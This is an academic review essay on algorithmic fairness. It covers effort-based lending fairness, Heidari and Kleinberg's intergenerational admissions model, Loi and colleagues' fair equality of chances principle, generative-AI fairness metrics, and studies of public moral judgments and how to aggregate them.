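*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) provides the strongest support for the 2019 paper's central claim. In mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men to gain approval, even when the model satisfied standard group criteria. Penalising this gap during training reduced it by more than half and changed the predictions modestly. A version that allowed for the effects of one feature on another reduced the gap by over 90%, but it also reduced accuracy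 more and led to higher expected losses for the lender. Fang and colleagues measure effort by a weighted measure of the changes needed for approval, so their result supports looking at effort but not using ranks.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, object to the whole approach because it counts the effort a person would have to make and ignores the effort they have already made. Two applicants may have reached the same income in very different ways. Their alternative multiplies a person's recent progress by a measure of the disadvantage they had to overcome. In a pre-registered experiment with 149 people, participants' judgments of the similarity between two defendants had a correlation of 0.71 with differences in the trend of their arrests and 0.50 with differences in the total. For household incomes, the figures were 0.79 and 0.65.

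The experiment may overstate the importance of trends, because participants had to rate the difference in trend before judging overall similarity. It also didn't test the disadvantage part of the measure, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate roughly from the childhood poverty rate of each person's race. Past and future effort seem to matter for different reasons, since past effort may affect what an applicant deserves now, while future effort determines whether a rejection is likely to last.

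### Opportunities across generations

The 2019 simulation follows a single round of responses. In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) consider an unlimited number of generations and ask how a planner should distribute a scarce opportunity such as a college place. The planner cares only about how many people succeed at college, and weights success t generations from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

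A share φ₀ of the population is disadvantaged and the rest, φ₁, is advantaged. Everyone has an ability a, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. There are places for a share α of the population. A disadvantaged student succeeds with probability σa, and an advantaged one with probability σa + τ, where τ is the head start from a richer background. If a disadvantaged student succeeds, their descendants start out advantaged.

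If σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, a poor applicant with ability 0.95 succeeds with probability 0.57, and a rich one with ability 0.65 succeeds with probability 0.59. A planner who looked only at the current generation would choose the rich applicant. But the poor applicant's success also enlarges the group from which later generations can draw strong candidates. If this makes it worth at least 3.5% more than the rich applicant's success, a planner who also considers later generations should choose the poor applicant. A planner can therefore prefer poorer applicants without any concern for equality.

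Heidari and Kleinberg prove that this preference is optimal as long as the disadvantaged share is above a tipping point:

φ₀* = 1 − (ασ/2τ)(1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ))),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number (and never more than 1 − α). One can recover the formula by supposing that all the places go to rich applicants and asking whether to give one to the ablest poor applicant instead. The poor applicant succeeds with probability σ. The weakest rich entrant succeeds with probability σ + τ − ασ/φ₁. A larger advantaged group would let the planner be more selective, which raises the payoff in each later generation at a rate of α²σ/2φ₁². The planner is indifferent when

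σ(1 + [γ/(1 − γ)] · α²σ/2φ₁²) = σ + τ − ασ/φ₁.

Solving for φ₁ and subtracting it from 1 gives the tipping point. If it is zero, the preference lasts for good and the disadvantaged group shrinks towards nothing. Otherwise the preference is temporary. With σ = 0.6, the formula gives:

| Places α | Head start τ | Weight on the next generation γ | Tipping point | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.61 | temporary |
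| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | lasting |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0 | lasting |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | temporary |

The case for a lasting preference for poor applicants is stronger when there are more places and when future successes are given more weight. A bigger head start for better-off applicants weakens it, because admitting poor applicants then means giving up more successes now.

These results assume that poor families are at least as likely as rich ones to change status for reasons unrelated to college. If rich families are more likely to fall than poor ones are to rise, the whole population gradually becomes disadvantaged unless the planner keeps intervening. Heidari and Kleinberg solved this case by computer. When nearly everyone was disadvantaged at the start, the best policy in their example left 60–80% of the population disadvantaged, because the short-run losses from a stronger preference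 would have been too large. From a better starting point, the best policy brought the share down to 30% or less.

The planner's reasons are very different from those based on equality of opportunity. On the Rawlsian version, a bigger head start for the rich gives equally able poor applicants a stronger claim to help, but in the model it can end the preference sooner. Even while the preference lasts, poor applicants don't get equal treatment for equal ability. In the first row of the table, just before the preference ends, a poor applicant needs an ability close to 1 to get in, while a rich one needs about 0.75. After that the planner applies the same threshold to both groups, but it is so high that no poor applicant can meet it, and 61% of the population stays disadvantaged.

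The instrumental argument is still useful against the objection that affirmative action must reduce overall performance. People can accept it without agreeing about what anyone deserves, but it holds only if the facts support it. In the model, the planner observes ability perfectly, and ability doesn't depend on background. The model also leaves out race and parents' decisions about how much to invest in their children. Heidari and Kleinberg warn against drawing policy conclusions from such a model alone.

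Researchers have since modeled how far fairness and performance are compatible over time. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study a lender whose decisions change people's credit scores, and define fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores. In a single round, fairness can cost the lender almost all of its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, simple policies of lending to people whose scores are likely to improve can close the gap at a low cost. This supports Heidari and Kleinberg's argument, though again only for a patient planner or lender.

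*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less hopeful result. In its model, two groups start out identical, and in every generation the college admits the best-qualified students while satisfying equality of odds. Chance alone still produces gaps between the groups, which fade and then return. If members of the group that is ahead also get a slight advantage, such as better connections, a gap that began by chance can become permanent. Heidari and Kleinberg's model can't produce such gaps because it treats the population as so large that luck averages out.

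## What justifies inequality, and who decides: the Carnegie Mellon years

Unlike the planner in Heidari and Kleinberg's model, anyone who uses the 2019 moral framework has to decide what people gain from a prediction and which of their traits can justify unequal gains. In later papers, Heidari examines these choices more closely and asks whether the public could make them.

### Replacing effort with a wider justifier

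Hospitals give more care to sicker patients, who have made no effort to be sick. Loi and colleagues therefore replace effort with a justifier, J, which can be need, responsibility, contribution or anything else that a theory of justice accepts as a reason for inequality. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

for every level j of the justifier and any two groups g and g′, where U is the benefit or harm. In words, people who are equal in what justifies inequality should have the same expected benefit whatever their group.

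The groups have to be socially salient, meaning that membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race and gender qualify, but being born on an odd-numbered day doesn't. If a court happens to acquit more innocent people born on odd days, the outcomes are unjust, but on this view the procedure can still be fair. A lottery for medical treatment is also fair, but its outcomes are usually unjust because it ignores need. Conversely, the procedure with the fewest unjust outcomes may be unfair if its mistakes fall mostly on one group. Loi and colleagues present the principle as necessary for fairness and leave open whether fairness requires anything more.

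The principle is weaker than the 2019 version, which compared whole distributions. Suppose every needy family in one group gets $500, while in another group, half of the equally needy families get $1,000 and the rest get nothing. The averages are the same, so fair equality of chances holds, but the 2019 condition fails. When there are only two possible outcomes, the two versions are equivalent.

As in the 2019 paper, treating the decision as the benefit and the true label as the justifier gives equality of odds, and reversing the roles gives predictive value parity. But both criteria now follow from one principle, without the doubtful link to Roemer's ranks.

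Loi and colleagues illustrate equality of odds with a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume that the just outcome is to pay for exactly those children who would otherwise drop out. Equality of odds then requires that Black and white children who would drop out have the same chance of being paid for, and likewise for those who wouldn't. This can look odd. Suppose that 50 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children would drop out, and the city pays for 80% of the children who would drop out and 20% of the others:

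| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Number paid for | 50 | 32 |
| Share of these who would drop out | 80% | 50% |
| Number not paid for | 50 | 68 |
| Share of these who would drop out | 20% | 6% |

The city seems to set a lower bar for white children. Loi and colleagues accept this because violating either criterion has some counterintuitive result, so the moral premises have to decide between them. The apparent lower bar seems less serious to me than the practical problem that the city can't easily observe who would have dropped out.

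If the payments work, the recipients stay in school, and they look in the records as if they never needed the money. Loi and colleagues set aside such effects of predictions on outcomes.

Loi and colleagues justify predictive value parity with a stranger example, in which a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 circuit and advises each of them whether they are safe enough to race. They assume that people advised to race have a full claim to survive, and that people who race against the advice have a weaker one. Survival is then the benefit and the advice is the justifier, so people given the same advice should be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. They admit that this theory of justice isn't fully plausible, and suggest insurance as a more realistic case, where people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims.

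In both cases the company's decision is the justifier, so the principle can be satisfied even if the company gave that advice or that premium to the wrong people. As in the exam example, predictive value parity can hold while nearly all the deserving members of one group get the wrong decision.

Often neither criterion fits. If the same payment is worth more to children in a poorer group, equal chances of payment don't produce equal expected benefits. Loi and colleagues think such cases may be the most common, but their conditions are slightly too strict. They suggest that equality of odds fits only when the benefit depends on the decision alone. It also fits when a loan helps people who would repay it and harms people who would default, provided the true label is the justifier. The principle then compares only people with the same label, and the loan affects them in the same way in both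 groups, so equal expected benefit still requires equal chances of getting the loan.

In *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, Baumann and Heitz (2022) worked from an earlier version of the principle and objected that it covered only two criteria. They showed that it also yields statistical parity if the decision is the benefit and nothing justifies inequality. If a legitimate trait such as income is the justifier, the result is statistical parity among people who share that trait. They also let users ignore some levels of the justifier. A bank that has no obligation to people who would default need only equalise approval rates among people who would repay, which is the narrower criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed. The objection is more about how Loi and colleagues applied the principle than about the principle itself, since the 2019 framework already yielded statistical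 parity in much the same way.

### Objections to the principle

The philosophers Brian Hedden, Robert Long and Fabian Beigang deny that fairness requires equality of odds. According to Loi and colleagues, Hedden and Long describe fair algorithms whose error rates differ between groups. Loi and colleagues reply that these groups aren't socially salient, so the examples don't show that unequal error rates between races can be fair.

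Loi and colleagues' reply is logically sound, but they don't explain why salience should turn a harmless statistical difference into an unfair one. They rely mainly on the intuition that it is unfair for courts to convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if race isn't the cause. Hedden could agree that the gap is troubling, perhaps as a sign of injustice elsewhere, and still deny that it makes the procedure unfair.

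Beigang describes an algorithm that is biased against young people and makes more false positive errors in one ethnic group only because more of that group's members are young. Suppose it wrongly flags 30% of harmless young people and 10% of harmless older people. If 80% of the harmless people in one ethnic group are young and 20% in another, the groups' false positive rates are 26% and 14%, although ethnicity makes no difference at any given age. Loi and colleagues answer that the algorithm is still unfair to the first group, provided the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society. That seems reasonable, because members of the group bear the extra errors whatever the cause. Their answer also implies that the same algorithm could become fair to the group if the two groups' ages converged.

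Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton raised a broader worry in 2020 about "small-scale ideal theorizing", the practice of imagining a perfectly fair situation and trying to remove any departure from it. In an unjust society, the labels may be biased, and the morally relevant facts may not match anything in the data. Loi and colleagues largely concede this, saying that there may never be a real-world label that meets the conditions for equality of odds. They consider even that conclusion useful. It gives people a reason to reject a criterion, but it is little help to a bank that has to decide with the data it has.

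### Applying the principle to generative AI

In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) use the principle to examine fairness tests for systems that produce open-ended text. They want test designers to specify the harm or benefit, the morally arbitrary factors that shouldn't affect it, and the morally decisive factors that may. Their formal definition again compares whole distributions.

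One of their case studies is Counterfactual Sentiment Bias, a metric from 2020. A tester gives a model two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether a friend is a baker or an accountant, and collects perhaps 50 completions of each. A second model scores how positive each completion is, and the metric is the distance between the two distributions of scores. In the paper's illustration, a completion about having a grand time scores 0.97 and one about hearing of problems scores 0.17.

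Truong and colleagues find trouble with each part:

- **Harm:** the scoring model may itself be biased, and it can miss patronising praise. The metric also has no threshold for when a gap is large enough to matter.
- **Arbitrary factors:** these are gender, country and occupation, but it is unclear why the designers chose the ten countries they did.
- **Decisive factors:** there are none, so any difference counts as unfair. Yet a gloomier text about one occupation might reflect its lower pay or longer hours.

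The last criticism is the most important because it could change the test's result. If working conditions can justify a difference in tone, a gap between bakers and accountants isn't enough to show bias.

The question about harm is also difficult for the framework. In lending, the benefit goes to the person the bank is deciding about. A sentence about an imaginary baker has no such recipient, and any harm depends on who reads it and what they come to believe. The metric compares texts instead of the people that fair equality of chances would compare. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the link between generated content and harm is unclear, and they don't test whether metrics designed with their framework would track real harms better.

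### What counts as a benefit

In the veil of ignorance paper, a benefit was a single number calculated from two labels. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object to measuring every part of a person's life on one scale, because this treats all of the person's interests as open to trade-offs. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. A library is of little use to someone who can't read or can't get there. What people can do therefore depends on their own characteristics and their society as well as their resources.

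London and Heidari hold that an AI system's effect on a person is permissible only if it meets two conditions. If the person could live above a minimum level in every basic capability, such as bodily health, they must still be able to do so afterwards. And for each of the lives open to them that were best by their own values, they must still have an option at least as good in every respect they care about.

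A system provides a meaningful benefit if it improves someone's basic capabilities or helps them pursue their life plan. A voice-controlled speaker that saves people from reaching for their phone usually does neither. A meal planner may do both if it helps someone with early cognitive decline stay independent.

Fair equality of chances can use capabilities as its measure of benefit, but this makes groups harder to compare. If one group gains more in health and another gains more control over its environment, there may be no answer to which did better. The two conditions don't help, because they compare each person's options with that person's earlier options. If two applicants need the last place at a college and neither had a place before, turning either away may satisfy both conditions.

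### Asking the public which criterion is fair

Roemer wanted each society to decide democratically what people are accountable for. While Heidari was still at ETH Zurich, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried asking people directly. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people with their race, gender and true labels, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory. A program chose up to 20 questions for each participant, using their earlier answers to infer which of four criteria they seemed to follow.

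| Criterion that matched a participant's answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal share of positive predictions that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. They also tested a version that displayed the gaps under each criterion, with 20 participants per scenario. Statistical parity matched the choices of 17 participants for crime but only 9 for cancer, so their claim that the finding still held in this version is true only for crime.

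There are other reasons for caution. The four criteria didn't include equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. Srivastava and colleagues tested those only in a separate version that left out statistical parity, and most participants in that version didn't clearly match any criterion. Statistical parity is also the easiest criterion to check, because one can ignore the true labels. On the 2019 reading, choosing it means assuming that people who go on to reoffend and people who don't are equally deserving. It seems unlikely that 80% of the participants believed that. They may instead have noticed which groups got the bad predictions.

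*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to this kind of research because such research assumes that people are good judges of what is fair. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. The objection applies to that claim. A survey can show that the public would resent a rule, which matters if the rule needs public support, but that doesn't show the rule is unfair.

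### Combining conflicting answers

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed a method for combining people's answers to moral questions on which they disagree. It used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data contained about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. The method estimates how much weight each person gives to features of the two outcomes, such as the number of deaths, and then averages the weights across people.

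Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does to a minority. They assume two groups whose members agree among themselves, and represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If options vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about a share φ/180° of choices, where φ is the angle between their arrows. The averaged arrow lies between the two. The minority's share of the disputes it wins is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's, divided by φ. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

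| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) similarly found that a combined model of actual Moral Machine data favoured plurality and majority opinions on choices selected for high disagreement.

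If people can misreport their weights, the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group gains by changing its report. (With a 30% minority, such an outcome exists if the angle is below about 155°.) This result assumes that people know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average, so it matters less for a website like the Moral Machine, but the bias in the table arises even when everyone is honest.

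The alternatives also have problems. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute, even if nobody exaggerates. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person gives the minority exactly its share and removes the incentive to lie, but it leaves an important decision to chance. Feffer and colleagues conclude that voting rules can't replace discussion between people with conflicting values. One can also question their standard of proportionality. It makes sense as a compromise between reasonable views, but if 30% of people thought that a patient's race should count against the patient, that 30% should win none of the disputes.

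### Whether people give the same answer twice

Averaging also assumes that each person has a settled view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which Heidari co-wrote, tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

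In the second study, participants gave their usual answer over 99% of the time on average to the three easy questions, and 86–88% of the time to the three hard ones. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. All but five of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one repeated question.

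People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They also wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal by each person's estimated priorities, with a correlation of 0.43 for the hard questions.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained models to imitate the participants. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73%. This small gap may understate how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other, because each same-person model learned from only one session, while the models of different people learned from all of a person's sessions. Even models trained on single sessions of a perfectly consistent artificial rule agreed only 89% of the time.

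Someone who wavers may just be indifferent between the patients, and their underlying view could still be stable. But researchers need close cases to learn where a person draws the line, and answers to those cases are the least reliable. Unstable answers can also undermine adaptive questioning, the technique used in the 2019 survey. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), also co-written by Heidari, found that adaptive questioning does no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when answers are very unstable or noisy.

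A hospital can't infer which patient the public prefers from a 53–47 split among people who change their answers about one time in seven, but it can learn much more from 99% agreement. Surveys like these therefore seem most useful for identifying rules that almost everyone rejects, and least useful for the close cases where a hospital would most want guidance. The samples were small and mostly American, and none of the participants had a stake in the result, so doctors or patients might answer more or less consistently.

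Researchers also make moral choices when they write the questions. The first kidney study described patients' past crimes and drinking, and the second described their obesity and expected working hours. Participants could ignore these details, but they couldn't add others they thought more important. Truong and colleagues want affected communities to take part in every stage of designing a fairness test, including choosing which harms to measure. But they accept that members of a community may disagree, and then someone still has to decide how to combine their views.
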